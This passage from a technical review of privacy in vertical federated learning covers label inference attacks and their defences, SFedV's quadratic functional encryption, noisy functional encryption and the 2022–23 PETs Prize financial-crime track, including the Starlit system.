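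After each batch, the label holder sends the gradient for the global model to the collaborator, which updates the master copy and sends it back. The label holders work without waiting for each other. In effect, each label holder runs an ordinary training process, and all the processes share the same models.

In tests on three standard image collections, four parties each held one of the four vertical strips of every image and a quarter of the labels.

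| Images | Pooled data | A quarter of the labels | Cascade method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.01% | 96.90% | 98.28% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.67% | 88.25% | 91.51% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.51% | 67.68% | 77.90% |

The middle column shows what the parties lose by relying on only one of them for labels. Using every party's labels raised accuracy on the photographs by ten percentage points. Xia and colleagues call their method nearly lossless. That is fair for the digits but not for the photographs, where accuracy was still almost five points lower than with pooled training.

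A slow label holder makes fewer updates, so its labels have less influence on the model. To compensate, Xia and colleagues raise its loss F to a power q greater than 1, which multiplies its gradients by q·F^(q−1). With q = 3 and a loss of 1, the gradients triple. Once the loss has fallen enough to bring this factor down to 1, the method returns to the ordinary gradient. On the photographs, this sped up training noticeably when the slow parties ran at half speed, and more when they were 95% slower than the fast one.

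The cascade method does not protect labels cryptographically. The parties exchange embeddings and gradients in the clear, and the gradients that a label holder returns depend directly on its labels. Xia and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption and secure computation as too slow and, for nonlinear models, too inaccurate. They argue that infinitely many inputs could produce the same embedding, so nobody can recover the exact features. Like the similar argument for FedV, this does not rule out a good estimate of the features, and it does not cover labels. In *Cascade Vertical Federated Learning Towards Straggler Mitigation and Label Privacy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that malicious parties could expose labels, and they add a defence. They report a better trade-off between label privacy and accuracy than with two common alternatives, which suggests that the defence alters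 the gradients rather than encrypting them.

### Later work and functional encryption

Papers still usually assume that one organisation holds all the labels. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning*, define the setting as having one party with labels, and Wu and colleagues restrict their survey to the same case. *LEA* (2026), a paper on attacks against labels, still describes this case as typical. Jin and colleagues allow for labels that not all parties share, and protect them with secure computation.

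PIVODL, FEVERLESS and the cascade method do not use functional encryption, and FedV assumes that all the labels come from one party. Qian and colleagues list differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, secure computation and trusted hardware as the protections for tree models, but do not mention functional encryption. A less prominent paper may still have combined functional encryption with distributed labels.

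## Attacks that recover labels despite encryption

The cascade method sends gradients in the clear. Encrypting them stops outsiders and the aggregator from reading them, but each party still needs a readable gradient or readable new weights to update its own part of the model, and both depend on the labels. In a label inference attack, a party uses what it holds to infer labels that another party wants to keep secret. This differs from leakage through functional keys, which exposes features to the aggregator, and from membership inference on the finished model.

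Yu and colleagues divide the protocols into two types, and some attacks work on only one of them. In aggregate protocols, a fixed function such as the S-curve turns the sum of the parties' outputs into a prediction. FedV and the protocol by Hardy and colleagues are both of this type. In split protocols, the outputs go into a global model that the label holder trains and keeps private, so the other parties' connection to the labels is less direct.

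### Solving for the labels in a batch

When an aggregate protocol trains a classifier, the gradient for one record has an entry for each class. The entry is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. Only the true class's entry is negative, so a party that receives these gradients can read the labels from the signs. Fu, Zhang and colleagues call this the direct attack in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (USENIX Security 2022). It recovered every training label in all six of their datasets.

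Homomorphic encryption blocks the direct attack by hiding the gradients of individual records. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, studied a protocol that uses this encryption. As in Hardy and colleagues' design, a third party decrypts the gradients, but here each party adds a random mask to its gradient before decryption and removes it afterwards. Only that party can then read the gradient, which is averaged over the batch.

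The average can still give the labels away. Suppose the bank and the shop train a logistic model on two customers, and the shop has two features, (3, 4) and (1, 2). The first customer repaid and the second did not, which only the bank knows. The model gives them repayment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, so the prediction errors are 0.4 and −0.7. Before scaling, the shop's gradient entries are

3·0.4 − 4·0.7 = −1.6 and 1·0.4 − 2·0.7 = −1.

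The shop knows its features and both sums, so it has two equations for the two unknown errors. The only solution is 0.4 and −0.7, and a positive error means the customer repaid.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version. Let Q be the gradient for the last layer of the party's local model, A the values that feed into that layer, and U the unknown gradients of the individual records. Then

Q = UA.

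With C classes, B records in the batch and M inputs to the layer, there are C·M equations for C·B unknowns. If B is no larger than M and the rows of A are linearly independent, the attacker can recover every label. Larger batches leave many possible solutions, but the gradient entries for each record must also add up to zero, with only one of them negative. The attacker needs only the signs of the entries, not their exact values.

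For these larger batches, the researchers used an optimisation program that searches for labels consistent with the observed gradient and needs no labelled examples. They tested it on colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The label holder had one half of each image and the attacker had the other.

| Records per batch | Labels recovered, CIFAR-10 | Labels recovered, CIFAR-100 |
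|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

Averaging over a batch is therefore weak protection, even for batches of 2,048. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) similarly finds that, in logistic regression, the party without labels can recover them from its own gradients under certain conditions on the batch size. The result extends to more than two parties. The paper also describes an attacker that is no longer semi-honest because it departs from the homomorphic protocol by adding its own ciphertexts, which relaxes the conditions on batch size.

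All of these attacks need the party's gradient, so a protocol that never revealed it should stop them. Liu and colleagues list a readable gradient among their attacker's requirements, but they did not test a protocol that withholds it. Such a protocol would have to hide the weights too, because their changes reveal the gradient. SecureML does this, but FedV and the protocol by Hardy and colleagues do not.

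### Using the party's trained local model

Fu and colleagues designed two further attacks that work on split protocols. During training, the gradients shape each local model so that its outputs help to predict the labels. In the passive attack, a party follows the protocol throughout training, then adds a small classifier to its local model and fine-tunes the combination on a few dozen records whose labels it knows. Later papers call this model completion. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could obtain these labels by buying them from its own employees.

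In the active attack, the party also enlarges its own updates during training so that the global model relies more on that party's features. This violates the protocol but is hard to notice, since the joint model's score changed by less than two points on every dataset.

The table shows how often the inferred labels were right. For CIFAR-100, an inference counts as right if the true class is among the attacker's top five guesses. The figures for the breast tissue images are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

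| Data | Labels the attacker had | Passive, training records | Passive, new records | Active, training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 400 | 62.7% | 43.2% | 67.3% |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 40 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 78.2% |
| Yahoo Answers texts | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Criteo advertising clicks | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
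| Breast tissue images | 70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The joint model itself reached only 71.3% on Criteo, and a coin toss would be right half the time, so the attack's result there is less modest than it looks. The attack's success also depends on how much the attacking party contributes. With an eighth of the Criteo features, the passive attack hardly worked. On the breast tissue images, the active attack's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten. An attacker that added features overlapping with another party's raised it to 0.76.

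Encrypting the messages does not stop the passive attack, because the attack uses only the finished local model and the party's own data. Fu and colleagues tested four defences that alter the gradients during training, including noise and compression. Altering the gradients enough to stop the active attack also made the joint model much less accurate. With the best of the four methods, cutting the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25% reduced the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 60%. Fu and colleagues did not test logistic regression or decision trees.

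To test how much joint training contributes to the passive attack, Fu and colleagues repeated it with an untrained local model and the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell from 80% to 17%, and they concluded that the trained model carries information about the labels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, dispute that explanation. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The highest value in the global model was 13 to 307 times the highest in the local models. They argue that local models mostly learn to extract features, and that the attacks succeed because features and labels in real data already correspond. When they reassigned the labels to remove this correspondence, the attacks became much weaker or failed.

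That experiment is more convincing than the accompanying proof, which claims that information about the labels grows from layer to layer. A local model computes every layer from the party's features alone, so no layer can contain more information about the labels than the features do. The estimates more likely rise because the information becomes easier to extract. On this reading, the two groups' results are compatible. Joint training gives the attacker a better feature extractor, which is most dangerous when the labels follow clusters already visible in the attacker's own data.

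Liu, Xu and colleagues propose moving layers from the local models to the global model. Moving one layer gave substantial protection, and moving three made the attacks no better than random guessing, with no extra computation. However, this may weaken the other parties' privacy, because their embeddings then come from fewer layers and are closer to their raw data.

### Matching groups of records to labels

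*LEA* (March 2026) describes a label enumeration attack that needs no labelled records. The attacker must know the number of classes, and its features must be good enough to sort the records into groups that roughly match those classes. The attacker does not know which label belongs to which group, so it simulates a first round of training under different assignments of labels to groups. It then picks the assignment whose gradient is most similar to the one it received in the real first round.

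Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments. A variant that handles two classes at a time reduces this to 190 simulated models, and the attack on ten handwritten digits took 82 minutes on a desktop processor. The researchers tested aggregate and split protocols:

- On 569 breast cancer records, the attack was right for 91.5–96.5% of labels. Three of the 30 features were enough for 91.2%.
- On the ten digits of MNIST, it reached 94.0% with an aggregate protocol and 82.8% with a split one.
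- On 150,000 loan records, it reached 81–94%. This is little evidence of a leak, because one label is about ten times as common as the other, and always choosing it would be right about 91% of the time.

The paper reports large gains over model completion, but the researchers ran model completion without the labelled records it needs, so its predictions were guesses. Their results for split protocols also depend on the global model starting with only positive weights. Neural networks normally start with both positive and negative weights, so the paper's attack may do worse on an ordinary system.

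The researchers say their attack works even when a protocol protects the intermediate values and reveals only batch gradients, though they report no experiment with encrypted training. They say it exploits the gradients supplied by the label holder. A party that never received a gradient would have nothing to compare its simulations with, but none of the work covered here tests this. Hiding gradients would not help when one class is much larger than the other, because an attacker can then match groups to labels by size alone, as the researchers point out for the loan data.

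Adding noise to the gradients did little to stop the attack, even at levels that clearly damaged the joint model. Compressing them helped somewhat on MNIST but not on the other two datasets. The researchers propose a defence in which the label holder swaps the labels according to a secret table before training and swaps the predictions back afterwards. This defence fails if the attacker knows a few true labels or if the classes differ greatly in size.

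### VMask: hiding the local model

*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what happens when a party cannot see its own trained model. It splits the weights of selected layers in the party's local model into two secret shares, one for the party and one for the label holder. The two train these layers on the shares. Whenever a layer is hidden or revealed, the label holder adds noise to its share so that the party cannot work out the true weights.

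To decide which layers to hide, the label holder trains a copy of the local model on its own small dataset, typically 1–5% of the size of the party's dataset. After each pass over the data, it runs the model completion attack on this copy and selects more layers to hide until the attack's accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Tan and colleagues call this limit a "privacy budget", but unlike the ε of differential privacy, it gives no guarantee against other attacks.

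The tests of VMask covered five types of model and 13 datasets, and included a version that hides every layer. The table gives three of the results. Training time is the total needed to reach a target accuracy.

| | Small network, digits as a table | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | DistilBERT, questions (TREC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy, no defence | 80.7% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Attack accuracy, VMask | 42.9% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
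| Attack accuracy, every layer hidden | 42.6% | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| Attack accuracy, untrained local model | 41.4% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Training time, no defence | 89 s | 560 s | 800 s |
| Training time, VMask | 290 s | 12,000 s | 1,400 s |
| Training time, every layer hidden | 440 s | 23,000 s | 2,200 s |

Hiding every layer removed the attacker's advantage from joint training, which supports the view that model completion depends on a readable local model. VMask did nearly as well on most models, but with DistilBERT, a language model, the attack stayed about eight points above the untrained level on average. The joint model lost at most 0.34 percentage points of accuracy when averaged over the datasets for each type of model.

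Tan and colleagues say that VMask reduces the attack to "random" guessing, by which they mean the accuracy of an attacker that starts with an untrained local model but still has its labelled records. For the digits in the table, that attacker is right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a blind guess. Cryptography cannot remove this part of the risk, because the attacker needs only its own features and the labels it already knows.

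The VMask paper describes the added running time as marginal. That is defensible for DistilBERT, where training took less than twice as long, but training ResNet18 took 21 times as long. The paper also reports that VMask was up to 60,846 times faster than earlier cryptographic methods. The slowest of those would have needed about 14 years to finish training, so the comparison must rest on an extrapolated running time.

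VMask assumes that the parties are semi-honest and do not collude. For ordinary fully connected layers, the batch must also be smaller than the number of inputs to a hidden layer, or the party could solve for the weights. But small batches make it easier to solve for labels from a gradient, and VMask leaves the embedding gradients readable. Tan and colleagues tested VMask only against model completion and recommend combining it with a defence that protects gradients.

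### Disguising the labels and gradients

Liu, Zou and colleagues designed such a defence against their batch attack. The label holder trains the joint model on disguised labels, in which each true class becomes a blend of other classes, and then translates the model's predictions back. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048, this cut the share of recovered labels from 89% to 25–30% and lowered the joint model's accuracy by about one percentage point. The defence hardly affected model completion, because an attacker with some true labels can learn the translation.

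In *LADSG*, Yan, Yao and colleagues (2025) try to stop labels from leaking through both the gradients and the local model, without cryptography. The label holder replaces each true label with probabilities spread over a few likely classes. It also sends the parties artificial gradients that are statistically similar to the real ones, and discards unusually large gradients to catch active attackers.

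Yan and colleagues tested LADSG against Fu and colleagues' passive, active and direct attacks on six datasets of images, text, loans and medical scans. They report that it cut the attacks' success rates by 30–60% while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 27% with LADSG and to 29% with artificial gradients alone, so the other two measures added little there. Training took about as long as with two earlier defences, each of which protects only the gradients or only the local model.

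The results for the direct attack are hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues report success rates of 70–80% for all three attacks without a defence, whereas Fu and colleagues' direct attack was always right. Yan and colleagues also used a trained global model in every test, although Fu and colleagues designed the direct attack for protocols without one. The evidence for LADSG is therefore stronger against the passive and active attacks. Yan and colleagues did not test LADSG against the batch attack from 2021, and the label enumeration attack appeared only after their paper.

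## Quadratic functional encryption hides the prediction errors, 2023

FedV's aggregator decrypts the prediction error of every record, which reveals the labels more directly than a gradient or a trained model would. When the outcome is yes or no and the predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, the error is positive for every yes and negative for every no. The aggregator can therefore work out the labels even in the version of FedV that keeps them encrypted, although it does not know which customers they belong to. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed SFedV, a protocol that computes the gradient of a linear model without revealing the errors to anyone.

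### What FedV gives away

The visible errors are one of three leaks that Chen and colleagues found in FedV. Another is that each party sees its own weights. Changes in these weights can reveal the gradient that Liu and colleagues' batch attack needs to recover labels.

The remaining leak arises because FedV sets up its encryption only once, so a key for one batch also decrypts the ciphertexts of another. Suppose the aggregator still has the key for the errors (1, 2), and the bank's feature values in the next batch are 3 and 5. Decrypting with the old key gives 3 + 2·5 = 13. If the errors in the new batch are 2 and −1, the new key gives 2·3 − 5 = 1. The aggregator then has two equations in two unknowns, whose only solution is 3 and 5.

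With batches of eight records, eight rounds could be enough to expose all of a party's feature values in a batch. FedV's secret choice of batches does not prevent this, because all the equations concern the same ciphertext. The key authority's checks do not prevent it either, because every key was legitimate when the authority issued it.

### One key for each feature

An inner-product key can multiply hidden features only by known numbers, which is why FedV has to reveal the errors first. But each entry in the gradient is also a sum of products of two hidden numbers, with the weights as coefficients. For the bank's feature, each record contributes

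bank × label − w_bank × bank × bank − w_shop × bank × shop.

A quadratic scheme can compute this sum directly. SFedV uses the multi-input scheme of 2022, and a round goes as follows:

1. The key authority sets up a new copy of the scheme and sends each party an encryption key.
2. Each party stacks its feature columns for the batch into one list and encrypts the list as a single ciphertext. The label holder also encrypts the labels. The parties send everything to the aggregator.
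3. Meanwhile, the aggregator uses the current weights to build a function vector for each feature. It sends the vectors to the key authority and gets back one functional key per feature.
4. The aggregator uses each key to decrypt one sum of error times feature value. It multiplies the sums by −2/S to get the gradient and updates the weights.

In the running example, the hidden numbers are the bank's feature values (2, 1), the shop's (3, 4) and the labels (6, 7). Six numbers have 36 pairwise products, so the function vector for the bank's feature has 36 coefficients. They fit in a table with six rows and six columns, and all the non-zero ones are in the two rows for the bank's values:

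| | Bank: 2 | Bank: 1 | Shop: 3 | Shop: 4 | Label: 6 | Label: 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bank: 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row gives 2·(−2 − 3 + 6) = 2 and the second gives 1·(−1 − 4 + 7) = 2, so the key returns their sum, 4. For the shop's feature, the second key uses the same coefficients in the rows for 3 and 4 and returns 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. Each −1 in the table is a weight with its sign reversed. After the update, the coefficients are −1.04 in the bank's columns and −1.11 in the shop's.

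The brackets contain the prediction errors, 1 and 2, but the aggregator sees only 4 and 11. FedV would reveal to it that the bank's first value plus twice its second is 4, whereas SFedV reveals only that two unknown errors, each multiplied by an unknown feature value, add up to 4.

The paper's pseudocode leaves out the minus signs on the weights, so the bank's key would return 34 instead of 4, although the equations are correct. The label holder encrypts its features and labels with the same key, but the underlying scheme has a separate key for each input of the function. The paper does not explain how the labels then enter the calculation.

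### A fresh setup for every batch

If the key authority kept the same master secret in every round, the aggregator could use a new key on an old ciphertext. It would then learn the old batch's gradient at the new weights, which would reveal more about the same customers. SFedV prevents this by starting a new copy of the scheme each round. If the aggregator applies a key from one copy to a ciphertext from another, it gets only a meaningless number.

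The drawback is that the authority must send every party a new key for every batch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FedV could avoid reusing keys in the same way, with the same extra traffic between the parties and the authority. This leak is therefore a flaw in how FedV uses its encryption, and fixing it does not require a quadratic scheme.

SFedV also processes each batch in two sequential stages, compared with six in FedV. FedV's parties cannot encrypt until the weights arrive, but SFedV's parties do not need the weights, so they can encrypt while the aggregator requests its keys. This could save a lot of time on a slow connection, provided the messages are not too large. However, SFedV's decryption needs a ciphertext from every party. If the shop loses its connection, the aggregator cannot compute any of that batch's gradient, whereas FedV can continue with a less accurate one.

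### Logistic regression

The S-curve is not a quadratic function, so Chen and colleagues replace it with the straight line that Hardy and colleagues used. The protocol needs only small changes. The aggregator multiplies the weights by ¼ before building the function vectors, and the label holder subtracts ½ from each label before encrypting it.

Suppose all the weights start at 0, the first customer repaid and the second did not. The bank encrypts ½ and −½ as the labels. Decrypting with the keys gives ½·2 − ½·1 = 0.5 for the bank's feature and ½·3 − ½·4 = −0.5 for the shop's, so the bank's weight should rise and the shop's should fall.

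Unlike FedV, SFedV has no version with the exact S-curve, because the aggregator never receives the scores it would apply the curve to. FedV's tests suggest that this matters little. In return, SFedV hides both the labels and the errors that would reveal them.

### What the operation counts leave out

The paper compares the two protocols by counting operations per batch. S is again the number of records in the batch, F is the total number of features and Fᵢ is the number that party i holds. The last two columns give the counts for eight MNIST images of 784 pixels each, with the pixels split equally between two parties.

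| | FedV | SFedV | FedV, eight images | SFedV, eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryptions by each party | S + S·Fᵢ | 1 | 3,144 | 1 |
| Decryptions by the aggregator | S + F | F | 792 | 784 |
| Functional keys | 2 | F | 2 | 784 |

SFedV uses fewer encryptions and decryptions than FedV, which Chen and colleagues call a "significant improvement", but the operations are not comparable. Most of FedV's encryptions cover one number each. In SFedV, a single encryption covers a party's whole part of the batch, which is 3,136 numbers in this example, and the label holder encrypts twice. The parties still encrypt all the same feature values.

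The decryptions differ even more. In FedV, decrypting one entry of the gradient combines eight encrypted values. In SFedV, the function vector has a coefficient for every pair of hidden numbers, so its length is

(S·(F + 1))².

For the eight images, each vector has 6,280², or about 39 million, coefficients, and the aggregator needs one vector for each of the 784 keys. Only 6,280 coefficients in each vector are nonzero. Software could avoid storing and sending the zeros, but the paper does not discuss whether key generation and decryption can skip them too.

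Quadratic decryption also uses pairings. Hong, Kim and colleagues, in *Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption*, measured 22 milliseconds per pairing with a common research library. At that speed, one pairing for each of the 784 keys would take 17 seconds per batch. FedV's largest test had 750,000 batches of this size, so those pairings alone would take about five months. Faster libraries would reduce that time, but each decryption needs more than one pairing.

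The search for the exponent also takes longer. In the earlier inner-product example, with three decimal places and 1,000 records, it took about 450,000 steps for each feature. SFedV's coefficients are weights, which the aggregator must also scale up to whole numbers. Keeping three decimal places of the weights makes the results 1,000 times larger and the search about 32 times longer, or roughly 14 million steps.

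Chen and colleagues report no implementation or timings. They show that one can compute the gradient this way, but not that one can train a model of useful size in a reasonable time. SFedV looks most plausible for small tables. With ten features and batches of eight, each function vector has 7,744 coefficients, and the aggregator needs only ten keys.

### How much "leakfree" covers

The paper's conclusion describes SFedV as "leakfree". The protocol does reveal less than FedV, but some participants still see a good deal.

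| | FedV | SFedV |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | All weights, every error, the gradient | All weights, the gradient |
| Key authority | Every error | All weights |
| Each party | Its own weights | Nothing about the model |

The key authority now sees the current weights, because the function vectors contain them. If it knows the learning rate, it can also work out the gradients from the changes in the weights between rounds. The paper's privacy goals include hiding the weights from the parties, but not from the authority. An organisation that regards the model as a trade secret would therefore need to trust the authority with it.

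The scheme protects the parties most clearly from each other. They receive neither gradients nor weights during training, so they lack the inputs for the batch attack and for model completion. However, the paper covers only training, not how the organisations would use the finished model. If the aggregator gave a party its final weights for making predictions, that party would have the trained local model that a completion attack starts from.

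The main theorem states that, in each round, the aggregator and the other parties learn nothing about a party's features. Taken literally, this claim is too strong for the aggregator, because 4 and 11 depend on the features. The encryption guarantees only that the aggregator cannot distinguish between two batches that produce the same results. The theorem also covers only one round at a time, so it does not limit what the aggregator can learn from hundreds of gradients.

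How much the aggregator learns depends on the batch size. If a batch contained only the first customer, the two sums would be 1·2 and 1·3. The aggregator would not know the error, but it would learn that the shop's feature value is one and a half times the bank's. Larger batches combine customers in each sum, which makes single records harder to recover but does not hide everything.

Ioniță and Ioniță summarise two attacks on neural networks by someone who sees the gradients. In the first, the attacker trains a classifier to infer private attributes of the data. In the second, which works poorly on batches, the attacker tries invented inputs and labels until their gradient matches the real one. SFedV's aggregator has the gradients and weights these attacks use, but the attacks were designed for larger models than SFedV can train.

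The protocol tolerates collusion among all but one of the parties, provided that the aggregator and the key authority do not collude with anybody. If the shop and the aggregator pooled their data, they would have the shop's features and the matching sums, which are the inputs to Liu and colleagues' attack on the labels. The authority could do more damage, because it can make a key for any quadratic function. For example, a key with a coefficient of 1 for the square of the bank's first value, and 0 elsewhere, would return 2² = 4 and so reveal the value except for its sign. In SFedV, unlike in FedV, the authority does not check the requested vectors, so the protocol relies on the aggregator to request the right ones.

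### Noise in the keys and faster quadratic schemes

SFedV gives the aggregator exact gradients. Zalonis, Armknecht and Scheu-Hachtel (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Functional Encryption* that a function's result may reveal too much about the data even if the encryption is perfect. Noisy functional encryption therefore builds random noise into the functional key. In the running example, a noisy key might return 4.3 instead of 4. The aggregator knows which function the key computes but not how much noise the authority added, so it cannot subtract the noise.

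Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis (2025), in *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, built a noisy scheme called DyNo and used it to train a logistic model. Their intended setting is medical studies in which each patient encrypts a record once and takes no further part. An authority such as an ethics committee issues the noisy keys and tracks the total privacy loss. Under the simple rule they give, the losses add up, so 100 training steps at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 10, although more refined accounting gives lower totals.

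DyNo handles only inner products. Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis avoided quadratic functions because all the efficient schemes for them needed pairings, which made them "rather slow". Their scheme ran in milliseconds, while comparable noisy schemes took seconds or longer. FedV had already trained a logistic model with inner-product functional encryption in 2021, although Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis describe theirs as the first. DyNo's advance is to add noise to the results and let the data owners go offline.

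A year later, the same group returned to quadratic functions with QUILT, a noisy scheme for data split in any way, including by column (Zalonis, Scheu-Hachtel and Armknecht, 2026, *A New Construction Method for More Efficient Quadratic … Schemes*). Training a private logistic model with QUILT was 4.8 to 6.8 times faster than with comparable schemes. The general construction does not depend on pairings.

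QUILT also attaches a tag to each ciphertext, and a party may encrypt only once per tag. With one tag per batch, ciphertexts from different batches cannot be combined. SFedV gets the same separation by replacing every key in every round. QUILT is therefore the closest later work to SFedV that includes experiments, and it adds the noise that SFedV lacks. But it is a different scheme, so its speed is weak evidence of how SFedV would perform. None of the later papers covered here reports running SFedV.

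### Neural networks

Quadratic encryption is poorly suited to neural networks because each layer raises the degree of the calculation. Two quadratic layers, for example, compute a polynomial of degree four. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (2019) therefore used a quadratic scheme for the first part of a network and left the rest unencrypted, so the server could see the intermediate values. It used this method only for predictions from a trained model.

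Hong and colleagues found a way to keep the intermediate values hidden. Each functional key except the last returns a layer's encrypted output, which serves as the input to the next layer. The last key returns a readable result. Random linear functions mask the values passed between layers. The method works for any number of quadratic layers and, according to its security proof, protects the data even if the server departs from the protocol.

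The method is extremely slow. For one iris flower with four measurements and a network with four hidden units, generating the keys took 1.05 hours and decrypting the prediction took 1.11 hours. For one breast cancer record with nine features, the two steps took 3.61 and 3.32 hours. The data owner's work took about a second in both cases. The iris dataset has 150 flowers, so decrypting one prediction for each would take about a week. Hong and colleagues did not attempt training, which would need many such passes plus the calculations that update the weights.

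Ioniță and Ioniță identified only two systems that train neural networks under functional encryption, CryptoNN and FENet. NN-EMD, which handles vertically split data, is a third.

*SecLoRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses functional encryption for a smaller part of training. Organisations fine-tune a shared language model on their own separate data in the ordinary way, and the encryption protects only the combination of their updates. To save work, each organisation describes its update by two small matrices whose product is the full update. Standard methods for adding up encrypted updates cannot multiply the matrices first. SecLoRA's encryption produces two kinds of ciphertext, and the aggregator can pair any of one kind with any of the other to obtain their inner product. The design deliberately permits this recombination, which counts as an attack in other schemes, but keeps each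 round's ciphertexts separate.

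## Trials on financial data and use in industry, 2022 to 2026

Most designers of these protocols tested them on their own computers with public datasets. In a competition held by the US and UK governments in 2022 and 2023, the organisers instead ran the entrants' code themselves, and independent teams then tried to break the best entries. The prize pool was $1.6 million, and according to the White House (2023), the final ranking depended on how well the entries resisted attack. One of the two tracks was about financial crime.

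### The task

Innovate UK's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) sets out a scenario in which the payment network Swift trains a model to spot anomalous payments. Swift holds the details of each payment, including the amount, the currency and both account numbers. It is also the only party that holds labels, which mark each payment as anomalous or not. The banks hold their customers' names and addresses and a flag for each account, which might show that the account is closed, frozen or under monitoring.

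The data is vertically split between Swift and the banks, but each bank knows only its own customers, so the account data is also split by record. As the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) points out, Swift needs an efficient way to find out which bank holds a given account. The parties also cannot put their rows in the same order, because one account can appear in many payments.

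All the data was artificial. Swift drew the payments from normal and uniform distributions and left out every statistical property of its real traffic, so a high score does not show that a model would catch real fraud. The difference in score between a private model and an ordinary one trained on the same data is more informative.

Privacy counted for 35 points out of 100, accuracy for 20, and speed and scaling together for 20. The organisers planned tests with the banks' data divided among one to ten participants. They excluded protected hardware (processors that seal data off from the rest of the computer) so that every entry would run on the same machines.

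### The finalists and the attacks on them

Qi reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that seven teams completed entries in the US financial track and four went on to face the attackers. The Visa Research team, which won a special prize for an entry based on secure computation, noticed that the flag was the only extra column the banks had.

This let teams avoid encrypting the whole training process, so the task was easier than the general case, in which each party has many columns and every training step needs mixed products. The winners, Scarlet Pets from Rutgers University, encoded information from the banks' accounts and added it to Swift's table, and Swift then trained a classifier on the result. The runners-up, PPMLHuskies, used a cryptographic protocol to compute joint features and then trained the model with differential privacy.

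Qi's summaries of the US entries mention homomorphic encryption, secure computation, private set intersection and differential privacy, but not functional encryption. In the UK, the University of Cambridge shared first place with a team called Starlit, ahead of the companies Faculty and Featurespace. Starlit did not use functional encryption. In Featurespace's design, described in Currency Research's *Closing the Context Gaps* (2025), each bank adds noise to its risk signals before sharing them. The protection depends on ε, so the article's claim that nobody could recover any sensitive information from these signals is too strong. The White House's list of winners does not describe the methods of Cambridge and Faculty.

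The attackers had two and a half weeks and full access to the US finalists' code. The winning attack team, from ETH Zurich, concentrated on the banks' flags. It reported attacks that worked across different designs and revealed with near-perfect accuracy whether an account was flagged. Every top US team had used differential privacy, and most had added cryptography, so the banks could learn little about how safe their flags were just from knowing that a design used these techniques. Qi does not say which entries failed, what ε they used, or whether the fault lay in the design or the code. If a model's score depends strongly on the flag, the score can reveal the flag even when the parties' messages are well encrypted.

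The second-placed attacker, a doctor working alone, searched the source code for mistakes that a security proof does not cover, namely errors in how the teams had implemented sound techniques.

### Starlit: a collector for the banks' flags

Abadi, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Starlit*, describe the joint UK winner. Their system adds a third-party collector, which receives the banks' data without learning whose accounts it concerns:

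1. Swift and each bank run private set intersection on strings that combine an account number, a name and an address. The bank marks each account with 1 if its details agree with Swift's and 0 if they don't.
2. For each payment, Swift sends the banks involved a random payment number and the account to look up.
3. Each bank finds the account's flag, changes it with a small probability, and sends it to the collector with the payment number and the result of the address check.
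4. Swift and the collector train boosted trees with SecureBoost, in which Swift, as the label holder, encrypts the gradients.

Swift sees names but not flags, and the collector sees the flags without knowing whose they are. Training involves two participants however many banks join, and if one bank drops out, the others can continue. Swift still needs the collector's help to classify new payments.

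If Swift and the collector colluded, they could use the payment numbers to link every flag to an account. The security proof considers each participant separately, so it does not cover this case. The noise would barely help. In randomised response, the standard way to add noise to a yes-or-no value, a bank reports the true flag with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Abadi and colleagues chose ε = 10, at which only about one flag in 22,000 changes.

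With a stronger privacy setting, false flags would far outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 accounts out of 10,000 are suspicious. At ε = 1, a bank changes 27% of the flags, so about 2,660 innocent accounts would be marked as suspicious, along with only 73 of the genuinely suspicious ones. Abadi and colleagues found in their tests that even a slight rise in the share of clean accounts marked as suspicious clearly hurt the model.

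By design, the system also lets each bank learn which of its customers appear in Swift's payments, and lets the collector count the payments between any two banks. The proof treats whatever SecureBoost reveals during training as permitted, so it sets no limit on that leak.

The tests used about four million payments and 500,000 accounts. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a model that ranks every anomalous payment above every normal one. Each model below had ten trees.

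| Depth of trees | Share of data sampled | Accuracy score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 0.47 | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 100% | 0.58 | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 40% | 0.65 | 1.1 hours |

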